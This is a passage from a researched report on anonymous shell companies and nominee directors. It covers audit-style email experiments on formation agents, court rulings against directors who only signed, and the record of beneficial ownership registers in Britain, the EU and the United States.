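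In 22% of their replies, providers asked for no identity documents, and in another 26% they asked for something less than a certified copy. In the rest, they either asked for proper proof or refused the business. The table gives the main results for the international sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | No ID needed | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
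| Control | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| FATF rule mentioned | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Penalties mentioned | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Extra payment offered | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

The researchers converted the first column into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get an offer of an untraceable company. A rate of 8.7% gives a count of 11.5. The count for the corruption email was almost the same, 11.3, though any trained provider should have recognised the warning signs. The terrorism email raised the count to 18.5.

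Findley and colleagues stress that providers asked the riskier-looking corruption customer for certified documents less often, 15.2% of the time against 18.9%. Much of that gap comes from providers that did not reply. Among those that did, about a third asked for certified documents in both groups. This is still a failure, because the rules call for greater scrutiny of such a customer, but it looks more like indifference than a preference for corrupt customers. Their claim that a significant proportion of providers can be bribed also goes beyond the data. Offering extra money reduced requests for certified documents, but it did not increase offers of anonymous companies, which fell from 8.7% to 6.0%, a change that was not statistically significant.

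To check whether silence was a polite way of turning down suspicious customers, the team sent the providers that had never replied a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

Untraceable companies were harder to get in tax havens than elsewhere, contrary to the havens' reputation. A customer had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to find one, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the providers who replied asked for no identification, and only 10 of 1,722 providers met the international standard. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, found the same ranking among 1,639 firms in 176 countries. They also found that firms in tax havens responded when an email invoked international law.

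The experiment measured whether anyone in the chain records the owner's name. It did not ask for nominee directors, so it cannot show how many companies have them. A nominee keeps the owner off the public record, and an agent who asks for no documents ensures that there is no private record either. In an earlier exercise, one provider had told customers who wanted confidentiality: "no information is taken, so none can be given." One American firm did suggest hiring someone's name without being asked. It told the terrorism-risk customer that a working Florida company would need "someone here to put their name on it", for at least $5,000 a month. ICIJ found nominees who cost as little as $90.

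The team repeated the study in 2020–21, after a decade in which governments had tightened the rules on paper. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that offers with no identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, fully compliant replies fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. (These figures include the American sample, so the earlier compliance rate is lower than in the table.) The team calls the comparison tentative because it searched more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed, with some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, having closed. The rise of just over one percentage point in anonymous offers is weak evidence that things got worse, but these figures show no sign of improvement.

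An untraceable company is of limited use without a bank account, so the researchers also tested the banks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024, *Banking bad?*) formed real shell companies, some with signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion and others innocuous, and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. The banks, like the formation agents, were remarkably insensitive to how risky the customer looked, as Findley and colleagues had already reported in 2022.

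## What have courts done to directors who only signed?

When a shell company has taken someone's money and neither the formation agent nor the bank can find its owner, the registered director may be the only person a court can reach. These directors tend to reply that they only signed. Judges in England, the Cayman Islands and Singapore have all held that only signing breaches a director's duties, with penalties ranging from nothing to a year in prison.

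### The Sark director

Philip Croshaw lived on Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 residents, and charged companies to use his name as a director. By January 1999 he had signed up 3,378 companies, which paid between £50 and £400 each (Piggott, 1999, *Stamping out the Sark Lark*). Even if each paid only once, the total would be between £169,000 and £1.35 million.

One of Croshaw's companies, a car-hire firm called Oldham Vehicle Contracts, collapsed with debts of £570,000. Its failure brought him to the attention of the Official Receiver, the British official who deals with companies that a court has wound up. In *Official Receiver v Vass*, the High Court in Manchester disqualified him from acting as a director of any British company. He held posts in 1,312 other companies at the time, and 16 of his companies had already gone into liquidation. He offered no defence.

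Croshaw broke no law by collecting directorships, since British law sets no maximum. But Mr Justice Blackburne, in remarks quoted by ICIJ, said the court would not tolerate someone who took on so many companies and then "totally abrogates responsibility". Croshaw was also convicted of five offences under the law on unsolicited goods because of the conduct of another of his companies, Invincible Industrial Chemicals, although he had known nothing about it.

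The Manchester ban covered only British companies. Guernsey's regulator borrowed the files and won its own ban in June 1999. He lost five directorships there, but Piggott reported that he might still have more than 2,000 in Dublin and the Isle of Man. The Isle of Man had recently banned another man, John Solly, from 1,810 companies after a similar British ruling. Other countries could therefore ban a nominee too, but each had to bring its own case.

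The British minister responsible, Kim Howells, announced that the government had "struck a fatal blow" against nominee directorships. He had some grounds for this on Sark. Piggott reported that most of the island's adults were thought to have had some part in the business, which brought in perhaps 10 to 15% of its income. One Sark director said fewer than 100 people were still in the business after the Manchester ruling, and another expected fewer than 30 once Guernsey began to license directors.

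But some of the signers had moved. ICIJ found the Petre-Mears couple on Nevis, while Jesse Hester, their former neighbour on Sark, had gone to Cyprus to start the Atlas business. The couple and the eight people linked to Atlas had held about 7,700 directorships by 2012, more than twice Croshaw's total. About half were in British companies, so the British courts had the power to ban these people too, but according to ICIJ, the British government never policed them.

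### What a director may leave to others

*Re Barings (No 5)*, decided in the same year, tested how much a director can properly leave to other people, which Croshaw's case did not do because he did not argue it. Barings was a London bank that collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid enormous losses. The government sought to disqualify senior directors who had failed to supervise the business. They were well-paid executives with real jobs, not nominees.

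Courts well beyond England have since adopted Mr Justice Jonathan Parker's statement of the law in that case, including the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2011). Directors have a continuing duty to know and understand the company's business well enough to do their job. They may delegate particular functions and place reasonable trust in the people who carry them out, but they must still supervise them. The supervision required depends on the facts, including the director's role in the company.

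The director of a company that owns ten flats, for example, can leave rent collection to an agent, but has to check the accounts often enough to notice if the rent stops coming in. The standard nominee agreement fails the first of these principles, because a nominee who has promised to act only on instructions, and is told nothing, cannot supervise anybody. The last principle is more helpful to defendants, who can argue that their own role was small.

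### Two relatives and a hedge fund

The Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund, a Cayman Islands hedge fund, was listed on the Irish Stock Exchange, which required at least two independent directors. The exchange counted directors as independent if they had no executive role with the firm managing the investments. Magnus Peterson, who controlled that firm, appointed his younger brother Stefan and their stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, a retired banker of about 79. Neither took a fee. Mr Justice Jones, the trial judge, found it hard to avoid concluding that Peterson had picked relatives to meet the legal minimum without having to deal with a real board.

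The fund was losing money, and Peterson hid the losses with interest rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other a variable one. The swaps showed large profits on paper, but the party that owed the fund this money was Weavering Capital Fund, a BVI company with almost no assets that Peterson also controlled. The reported value of the swaps rose from $15.9 million at the end of 2005 to $626.6 million at the end of 2008. From mid-2006 they generally made up more than 70% of the fund's reported net worth, although the fund's rules limited exposure to any one trading partner to 20% of its assets. Ekstrom was a director of the BVI company throughout, and Stefan Peterson until 2006, but both thought it was dormant.

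The two directors met about four times a year and signed minutes that Magnus Peterson had drafted. The fund's administrator, PNC, which kept its accounts, sent them a report of five to seven pages each quarter. In 2005 PNC asked them what information they wanted in it, and the judge saw no evidence that they replied. In almost six years they never asked anyone from PNC to attend a meeting. The report they received in November 2008 named the BVI company in a four-line note on the last page. Stefan Peterson testified that he had missed it, and Ekstrom admitted that he had not read the page.

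Jones calculated the loss by asking what the directors would have done if they had read the note. He concluded that they would have recognised the name of a company they believed to be dormant, called in lawyers and stopped paying investors who were withdrawing their money. Instead, the fund paid out another $141.6 million by the end of February 2009, at least $111 million more than a realistic valuation would have justified. In August 2011 he gave judgment against each director for $111 million.

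Their defence rested on Article 182 of the fund's own constitution, under which directors were liable to the fund only for "wilful neglect or default". An exculpation clause like this prevents a director from being liable in the first place, whereas an indemnity, which Article 182 also contained, covers the director's liability afterwards. Under a 1925 English case, *Re City Equitable*, neglect is wilful if the director knows that he is breaching his duty and intends to, or if he is reckless, "not caring" whether he is breaching it. Jones inferred that the neglect was intentional, because the directors said they knew they had a duty to supervise, yet they had done nothing about it for almost six years. In his view the clause protected directors who "do their incompetent best", and these two had made no attempt to supervise.

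The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal reversed the award in February 2015 (*Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom*). Sir John Chadwick agreed that both men had plainly breached their duty by not reading the report properly, but held that their conduct was equally consistent with gross negligence, or with an honest mistake about how much supervision their role required. Jones had relied heavily on Ekstrom's signature on the minutes of two meetings that never took place. Chadwick pointed out that Ekstrom had written the true date, "23/12", by hand beside the typed dates, which looked more like ineptitude than an attempt to deceive.

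The court also held that a director is reckless only if he at least suspects that he may be breaching his duty. The liquidators, who were suing on the fund's behalf, had objected that a director who wondered whether he was doing enough and carried on regardless could then be liable, while one who never thought about his duties would be safe. Chadwick based his answer on nineteenth- and early twentieth-century railway cases about wilful misconduct. He may well have read them correctly, but the liquidators were right that interpreting the clause this way gives directors a reason not to think about their duties.

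Ogier's *Weavering Litigation* (2015), by the law firm that acted for the liquidators, suggested that a court might be slower to believe that a professional director did not know he was falling short. This may be optimistic. In 2018 the Grand Court applied the same test to a director from DMS Governance, and her side won, according to the commentary listed with the law report of *Peterson and Ekstrom v Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Ltd* (2015). Changing the wording of the clause that excuses directors would probably do more. Ogier noted that many newer funds no longer excuse gross negligence, and thought the appeal court had seemed to accept that these two directors were grossly negligent. The clause would not have protected them in England, Jersey or Guernsey, where such clauses are unenforceable, according to Collas Crill's *Cayman Islands Court of Appeal untangles directors in the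 case of Weavering* (2015).

Magnus Peterson was punished later than his relatives and much more heavily. Britain's Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation of him in September 2011 (*Weavering Capital UK*, 2015), only days after the $111 million award (The Independent, *Judge sends tough signal on fraud*). For some months, the two men who had signed the papers faced ruin while Peterson, who had arranged the fraud, faced no criminal case. In 2012 he lost a $450 million civil case and became bankrupt, and the agency reopened its investigation. A jury convicted him of eight offences, and he received 13 years in prison.

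Investors probably bore most of the loss, which Fraud Intelligence's *Weavering hedge fund founder convicted of fraud* put at $530 million. The liquidators did recover money from one investor, the Swedish bank SEB, from which Ekstrom had retired. SEB had cashed in its shares in full at the inflated price, while others got only a fraction of what they were owed. In *Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken AB (Publ) v Conway and another* (2019), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the Cayman Islands, required SEB to repay the money even though the bank had already passed it on to its clients. The law firm Bedell Cristin gives the sum as about $8.2 million plus interest, or 1.5% of the investors' losses.

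### Prison in Singapore

Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, so local accountants take the role for foreign clients for a fee. One of them, the chartered accountant Abdul Ghani bin Tahir, was the director of about 20 companies. According to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Abdul Ghani bin Tahir v Public Prosecutor* (2017), he set up World Eastern International in December 2011 for a client named Sima, whom he had never met or spoken to. An intermediary, Nadia Monica, had emailed him the request. The minutes of the company's first board meeting listed him as present when he was abroad. He signed a resolution that gave Sima sole control of the bank account, then sent the chequebook and the online banking token to Romania by courier.

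Over the next few months, Abdul Ghani had many warnings. Police interviewed him about suspected money laundering by another company he had set up through Monica, and banks closed that company's accounts. From April 2012, World Eastern's bank sent him seven notices asking for the return of payments. He forwarded them to Monica, who did not reply. Six deposits from deceived victims, about $322,000 in total, went into World Eastern's account, and money left within three days of each one.

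Under Singapore's anti-laundering law, a company's officer commits an offence if the company launders money and this is attributable to the officer's neglect. Prosecutors must prove that the company laundered money, but they do not have to convict it first. The trial judge found Abdul Ghani guilty of six of these offences, and of failing to use reasonable diligence as a director. He said Abdul Ghani had regarded himself as a mere "tool for foreigners", on the board only because the law required a local director. The High Court upheld the convictions but cut his prison sentence from almost 27 months to 12 and added a S$50,000 fine. His five-year ban from directorships also stood. According to Clifford Chance's *First prosecution in Singapore of a director for company money laundering* (2017), he was the first director in a reported Singapore case to go to prison for a lack of diligence. Sima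 and Monica had left Singapore in December 2011 and never returned.

The Singapore High Court's guidance for later cases was milder than its sentence. The court said that a merely negligent director should normally be fined for a breach of the diligence duty alone, because prison might discourage honest business. It abandoned that approach eight years later in *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025).

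Zheng, also a chartered accountant, had set up or joined the boards of 384 companies, mostly for clients in China, charging S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year for each. When he could no longer keep up with demand, he hired an unemployed man, Er Beng Hwa, who became a director of 186. Er's pay began at S$50 a year per company. Zheng told him he only had to sign the forms for registering companies and opening bank accounts. In 2020 fraudsters used one of Zheng's companies to receive $64,630 from an American firm, and one of Er's to take more than $2 million from three other victims. Neither man had met the clients or looked at a bank statement.

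The trial judge treated this as negligence and fined Zheng S$8,500, the amount he charged six to nine of his 384 companies for a year. The maximum fine for each offence was S$5,000, so no fine the judge could have imposed would have made the business unprofitable. Prosecutors appealed, and in February 2025 the High Court replaced the fines with ten months in prison.

Chief Justice Menon distinguished between a director who makes a mistake while trying to run a company and one whose business depends on not checking what the company does. Zheng admitted that he knew his duties, so he had meant to neglect them from the start. Menon called worries about discouraging commerce in such a case "wholly misplaced." Singapore courts now presume that professional directors who work this way should go to prison, unless they show why they should not.

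Zheng's lawyer argued that it would be unfair to punish him for frauds he could neither foresee nor control. The court partly agreed. It gave the sums stolen less weight than the director's own fault, because the amount a criminal passes through an account is largely a matter of luck. It held that the harm every such director does is to supply a company "ripe and ready for abuse by others". By this reasoning, a nominee has done wrong even if no client ever commits a crime, although prosecutors are unlikely to notice such cases.

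Zheng's contracts with his clients limited his duties to signing statutory forms and board resolutions, and stated that he would take no part in management. He had assured Er that such an engagement letter would "manage his risk". In court the contracts were evidence against Zheng, because they showed that he had planned to do nothing. Jones had reasoned similarly about the Weavering directors and been overruled, but in that case the liquidators had to prove what two men were thinking, and both denied any knowing breach. Zheng had pleaded guilty, and his contracts described his plan.

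Er also pleaded guilty, and received a S$4,000 fine and a ban. The fine equalled his original annual fee for 80 companies, so in proportion to his earnings it was far heavier than Zheng's first sentence. But only Zheng, the agent who had organised the business and kept most of the money, went to prison. The court therefore looked beyond the registered director to the agent, but not to the clients, who were outside Singapore.

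### How often it happens, and whether it deters

Few nominees end up in court. In *Chai Chung Hoong v Public Prosecutor* (2023), the Singapore High Court dealt with another local director, charged with failing to supervise four companies. But nominees are much harder to count than judgments, and official totals do not separate them from other directors. In 2013 the UK government reported about 1,200 director disqualifications a year, or about one for every 2,100 companies. Company Record's blog post *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name* gives a lower total of 932 for 2024–25, of which about four-fifths were bans that directors accepted without a trial. An unknown number of the people disqualified were nominees. Others were controllers who had never appeared on the register, and according to the post, the agency responsible does not publish a precise figure for them either.

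According to LexisNexis's summary, the British government's 2013 paper also estimated that the average ban, which lasts about six years, saves the economy roughly £85,000 in damage the director would otherwise have caused. A ban stops someone who runs companies badly from running any more, but a nominee's clients can hire a replacement the next day, so the estimate is less convincing for nominees.

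In Singapore, the law punished the signer and missed the controller, mainly because the signer lived there and the client did not. In Weavering, the controller, Peterson, went to prison and the signers paid none of the $111 million. Investigators always knew who the controller was. Peterson was named in the fund's prospectus, and he used his relatives to fill board seats, not to hide. When a nominee is used to conceal the owner, the signer is likely to remain the easier target.

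Defenders of the present system can argue that the number of cases matters less than their deterrent effect, since one well-publicised prison sentence may persuade hundreds of accountants to give up the work or start reading bank statements. Sark's trade did shrink after a single ruling, which gives this argument some support. Zheng, however, opened a branch in Shenzhen to find more clients in November 2019, two and a half years after the High Court had sent a man in the same profession to prison for much the same conduct. His case doesn't show how many others were deterred. Measuring that would require counts of nominees before and after a ruling, which none of these cases provides.

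Deterrence is probably more likely to work in Singapore than it was in Britain, because of the residence rule. British law does not require directors to live in the country, so a signer from Sark could move to Nevis and go on serving British companies. A Singapore signer who moves abroad to escape the courts can no longer provide the local residence that clients pay for.

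## Have ownership registers found the people behind the names?

The Singapore courts could punish local accountants because the company records led to them, but the records led no further. An ownership register is an official list of companies' beneficial owners. It is supposed to show who is behind a hired director, because the company still has to state who controls it. Britain opened its register to the public in 2016, and the EU told its members to do the same until its highest court ruled against public access. The United States built a register closed to the public and then exempted almost every company from it. British officials have now confirmed the identity of most of the people on their register, but it is much harder to find out whether those people control the companies.

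### What companies have to report

FATF's Recommendation 24, tightened in March 2022, sets the common standard. Every country must make companies find out who their beneficial owners are. A public body must also hold the information, unless another mechanism gives the authorities access just as quickly. The record must be up to date, which normally means adding any change within about a month. FATF asks countries to consider public access but does not require it.

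Recommendation 24 also requires the record to be accurate, which means somebody has verified both the owner's identity and status. If a company names Jane Smith as its owner, a passport and a photograph can show that she exists and is the person who registered. To verify her status, an official would have to confirm that the shares are really hers and that nobody else gives the orders, which might take bank records, private contracts and an interview. FATF lets countries vary the amount of checking with the risk, so checks on status can be rare.

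Britain made companies responsible for finding their own owners. Under the original rules, described in Global Witness and Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* (2017), a company had to identify its "people with significant control", confirm their details, write them in its own records and send them to Companies House, the British registrar. Besides anyone above the 25% threshold, these people can include a relative who has stopped running the family firm but still approves its big decisions, as Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains. The difficulty is that a hidden owner controls the company that fills in the form.

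By December 2026 the three systems differed in almost every respect.

| | Who must report | Who may look | Proof of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Nearly all companies, and foreign companies that own British property | Anyone, free of charge | A check on each director and owner |
| EU | Companies in every member state | Authorities, banks and others with a legitimate interest | Varies by country |
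| US | About 20,000 foreign companies | Authorities and, in principle, banks | A copy of an identity document |

### What the British register contained

In 2018 Global Witness and a group of volunteer data scientists analysed more than ten million British company records. For most companies, the new duty to name their owners was simple. About 3.6 million, or 87%, had named at least one owner, and the average was 1.13 owners per company.

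Another 335,010 companies had stated that they had no qualifying owner. This can be true, for example of a company with five equal shareholders, but Companies House asked for no evidence. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% made this statement, but at a few addresses 99% did. At one Leeds business centre, 95% of 1,157 companies made it, and 761 of those had the same director, a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion. A further 10,150 companies named a foreign company as their owner, even though the rules required such an owner to come from a country with an eligible stock exchange and these did not. Nearly three-quarters of these foreign owners had links to secrecy jurisdictions, where ownership records are closed to the public.

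The Ukrainian bank PrivatBank accused its former owners of taking about $1.7 billion through loans to three British companies. The former owners denied it. In 2017, with the register in force, all three companies stated that they had reasonable cause to believe they had no qualifying owner. In early 2018 two of them, which had allegedly received $1.2 billion between them, changed their answer and named a man with an address in Dnipro, where PrivatBank has its headquarters. He may have been the owner, but nobody at Companies House was responsible for checking.

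The data are more encouraging when directors are compared with owners. More than 800 people were directors of over 100 companies each, but only 31 people were registered as owners of that many. Global Witness concluded that the rules had forced many companies with nominee directors to reveal much more about who controlled them. That is probably right for some of them, since a formation agent has less reason to lie when the client has nothing to hide. But the figures would look the same if clients had registered their spouses and cousins as owners, because each relative would appear only once or twice.

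Later data suggest that the gaps persisted. In *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) counted 6.1 million companies and other entities, of which 1.2 million (20%) listed no individual owner. About 1.1 million of these, or 18% of the total, had no ownership record of any kind, compared with the 13% that had no named owner in 2018. The two studies may have counted different sets of companies, so this is weak evidence that the gaps grew, but better evidence that they had not shrunk after seven years.

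Some of the entries were impossible. In 2018 one of the registered owners had not yet been born. In 2025 one company listed 41 people who each held between 25% and 50% of the votes, a total of at least 1,025%. A simple computer check would have rejected both filings. One man was the registered owner of 1,296 companies in 2025, more than anyone else. He had links to a formation agent that sells ready-made companies, so he may really have owned them while they were for sale. Jofre and Knobel still wanted the authorities to check that nominees were not standing in for real owners.

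### Twelve million identity checks

For most of its history Companies House had little power to question a filing that was complete and properly delivered. From March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 let the registrar query, reject and remove information. The Act also required directors and owners to prove who they are from 18 November 2025.

A person can verify their identity either through the government's online identity service for free or through an authorised corporate service provider, which is a formation agent or similar firm that Companies House has approved. They then get a personal code to use for each company role. A company's directors must now verify their identity before it can be set up, and its owners must do so within 14 days. Directors of existing companies had to verify by the date of their company's next annual confirmation statement, which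 spread the work over a year.

At the end of that year, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied. Verification had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 wrong addresses for owners. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) puts compliance at 88.1% on 11 November, with another 11.4% of companies on the way to compliance or enforcement. If the register is about the size that Jofre and Knobel found, this 11.4% is nearly 700,000 companies. The registrar expects all companies to have complied or to be on one of those routes by the end of March 2027, and plans to add notes to the public entries of companies with overdue checks.

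These are good results for a law that affected millions of people in twelve months, and the corrections alone make the register more useful. But the total of 12.18 million counts appointments, so someone with 500 directorships can be counted 500 times. Companies House has not published how many companies each verified person serves, which would be more informative about nominees. The use of approved agents is another reason for caution. They have a legal duty to check customers, but so did many of the agents who offered Findley and colleagues companies without asking for any identification.

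### Why the EU closed its open registers

The EU has required its member states to keep ownership registers since a 2015 directive, which let members of the public see an entry only if they showed a legitimate interest. A 2018 directive removed that condition, and two cases from Luxembourg challenged the change. A businessman known as WM argued that publishing his details exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. The company Sovim argued that open access violated its owner's right to a private life.

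On 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim*, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the 2018 change that had opened ownership registers to the general public. The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious intrusion into privacy, but they objected to giving everyone access. A stranger could use an open register to piece together someone's wealth and investments, then keep the information or pass it on, and the owner would have little defence against misuse. The European Commission had said that legitimate interest was hard to define consistently. The court replied that this did not justify opening the registers to the whole public. It added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest.

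Luxembourg and the Netherlands shut off public access to their registers almost immediately after the judgment, while Latvia kept its register open. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) reports that the Financial Times called the judgment a "gift to oligarchs under sanctions", and notes that one of the grounds for it was the lack of evidence of public benefit. Both sides had a point. Most owners of small companies are not under suspicion, and a criminal looking for someone to extort could use an open register as easily as a reporter could. But a reporter who must prove a legitimate interest in a company before seeing who owns it may not yet know which company to investigate.

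The EU tried to settle who may see ownership registers by defining legitimate interest in its 2024 anti-money-laundering package. Directive (EU) 2024/1640 presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics working on money laundering have a legitimate interest. It also extends access to people about to do business with a company and to several kinds of public authority. National registers normally have 12 working days to answer a request. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt these access rules and have until 10 July 2027 to adopt most of the rest, including a power for registrars to inspect a company's premises when they doubt its filing. This would let an official investigate an owner's status, though the directive cannot guarantee that member states will pay for many inspectors.

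### America's empty register

In January 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which created a non-public ownership database for law enforcement and other authorities at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The act excluded nominees from its definition of a beneficial owner, so a company that reported its nominee instead of the real owner would have broken the law. About 32 million companies had to report under the rule that took effect on 1 January 2024, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

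Courts blocked the rule nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025, and on 2 March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American citizens and companies. Later that month FinCEN exempted all domestic companies, which left the rule covering about 20,000 foreign companies, or one in 1,600 of the original number. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

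The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A foreign official can therefore form an anonymous company in the United States and report nothing to FinCEN. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The saving for small businesses is real, but the claim about security is harder to accept. Of the agents Findley and colleagues emailed, those selling American companies had the worst record on identity checks.

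FinCEN also announced that it would delete the ownership information Americans had already reported. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) argues that the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses from an act that Congress passed to cover them, and that the deleted records might include evidence of unsolved crimes. The law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that the states have asked the court to halt the deletion but that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun. The exemption stands while the case continues.

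Meanwhile, a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, held the Corporate Transparency Act constitutional on 16 December 2025. Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* explains that the judges saw the act as a regulation of economic activity because it limits what companies can do anonymously. MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges in October 2026. A future administration could therefore restore the reporting duty without a new law, though it would have to collect any deleted records again.

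American banks still have to ask a company who owns it when it opens an account. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN called this an important control but acknowledged that it must revise the rule. For now, the bank's records may be the only place where an American company has to name its owner, and that information comes from the customer.

### Did transparency change what buyers did?

A register might deter some owners even if nobody checks it, because they would rather stay away than risk being named. Two studies by Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi tested this on property purchases, where an anonymous buyer can store a great deal of money in one transaction. They found an effect in Britain but none in the United States.

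The British study concerned a separate register for foreign companies that own property in the UK. A prime minister had promised it in 2016, but little happened until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Parliament then passed the law in just over two weeks. From August 2022 a foreign company could not get legal title to British property unless it had reported its owners, and companies that already owned property had to report theirs by the end of January 2023.

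Collin and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing purchases by companies from tax havens with purchases by other foreign companies before and after the announcement. If, hypothetically, haven purchases fell by 30% and the others fell by 10%, the method would attribute the 20-point gap to the law. This guards against mistaking a general slump in the property market for an effect of the register. The team also published its main analysis plan before looking at the post-invasion data, which made it harder to choose whichever comparison gave the best result.

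Relative to the comparison group, haven companies' purchases fell significantly and stayed lower, and their property holdings fell by around 5%. The drop remained when the researchers left out the havens that Russians favour, so sanctions on Russians probably do not explain it. The researchers also did not find that buyers had moved to suspicious British companies. But existing owners did not rush to sell, and house prices in areas popular with offshore buyers did not change noticeably. A significant share of the companies had kept their real owners off the register, some through trusts, and holdings fell less in the havens with more such companies.

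*The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) examines orders that FinCEN began issuing in 2016. They required title insurers, which protect buyers against flaws in a property's ownership, to report the people behind any company that bought an expensive home without a mortgage. The orders began in Manhattan and Miami-Dade and spread to some 20 more counties by 2018. Only the authorities could see the reports. The study drew on 39 million transactions from 2014 to 2019, according to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, and used the counties' different starting dates to separate the orders' effect from other changes.

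Collin and colleagues found no lasting change in the number, value or share of cash purchases by companies. They also found no sign that buyers had kept prices just below the level that triggered a report, as buyers in New York do to avoid a property tax. This suggests that the reporting orders did not worry buyers much. An earlier study had reported a fall of about 70% in cash purchases by companies, but Collin and colleagues traced most of that result to mistakes in identifying which buyers were companies.

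The team considered whether these markets held too little dirty money for a fall to show up, but thought weak enforcement was the better explanation. The government had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the reports. In the later paper they credit the British effect to the register being public. That may be part of it, but another difference between the two laws could matter as much. In Britain, a foreign buyer who reported nothing could not legally own the property, so the penalty applied without any investigation. The studies cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of the penalty.

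A wider American test now looks unlikely because a federal court in Texas set aside FinCEN's broader reporting rule for residential property on 19 March 2026 (Vetri and Stapp, 2026, *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*).

### A nominee can pass the check

Sarah Petre-Mears, the nominee on Nevis, was a real person who signed her own name, so she could have passed the British identity check and used her code for every company she served. Er Beng Hwa, the unemployed man Zheng hired in Singapore, could have passed it too. The check would have been harder for whoever used the name of Erik Vanagels, the elusive Latvian, because they would have needed the man himself or a convincing fake.

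Identity verification works against invented people and stolen names. A record of who verified, and when, should also help to tell paid nominees from victims of identity theft, because a verified director will find it hard to claim later that she had nothing to do with the companies. But verification cannot show whether she decides anything. A law requiring a verified human in charge of an AI-run company would have the same limit, since it would establish only that the human exists.

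The first convictions for breaking the new rules show that checking a director's identity does little to establish whether that director is in control. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that a London court fined three directors of two small companies in September 2026. One woman was fined £166 for taking part in board decisions and signing the accounts without verifying her identity. Her fellow director had verified his own identity but was fined £307 for letting her carry on. The third was fined £80 for signing her company's accounts while unverified. They had ignored several chances to comply, so the fines were reasonable. But the court punished a director who was apparently doing the job, while a director who had verified on time and then signed whatever arrived would have committed no offence under these rules.

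A nominee director can pass the check without lying, since she really is the registered director. A company lies when it names a nominee as its owner, or states that it has no owner. Defenders of registers point out that the hidden owner could once stay silent, but now somebody has to file a false statement. Since the 2023 Act, filing false information without a reasonable excuse is an offence in Britain, with up to two years in prison for doing it knowingly. Prosecutors don't have to prove bribery or money laundering. This is a real gain, and it gives a nominee owner a reason to ask for more money or to refuse. But prosecutors still have to show that the named owner is not the real one, which usually means finding the private papers or persuading the nominee to talk.

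Defenders also argue that registers save investigators time. An officer who once had to write to three countries can look up a British company in a minute. Global Witness reported that people were searching the British ownership data about 500,000 times a day in April 2018. By contrast, a confidential arrangement for sharing such information between Britain and its overseas territories had handled just over 70 requests since 2016. People use a free and open record far more, but most of those searches probably came from lenders, suppliers and curious members of the public, and neither figure counts solved cases. Even a false entry can help, because it gives the police someone to question.

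The last argument is that computers can search a whole register for patterns that no single entry would reveal. This is how the Leeds business centre was found. Global Witness also gave companies a point for each of a set of warning signs, and found 2,682 with three or more. It matched owners with other lists and found 345 companies whose owner was a disqualified director. Such searches need the full data, so an EU journalist with permission to look up one company cannot count how many others share its owner unless the register also releases its records in bulk.

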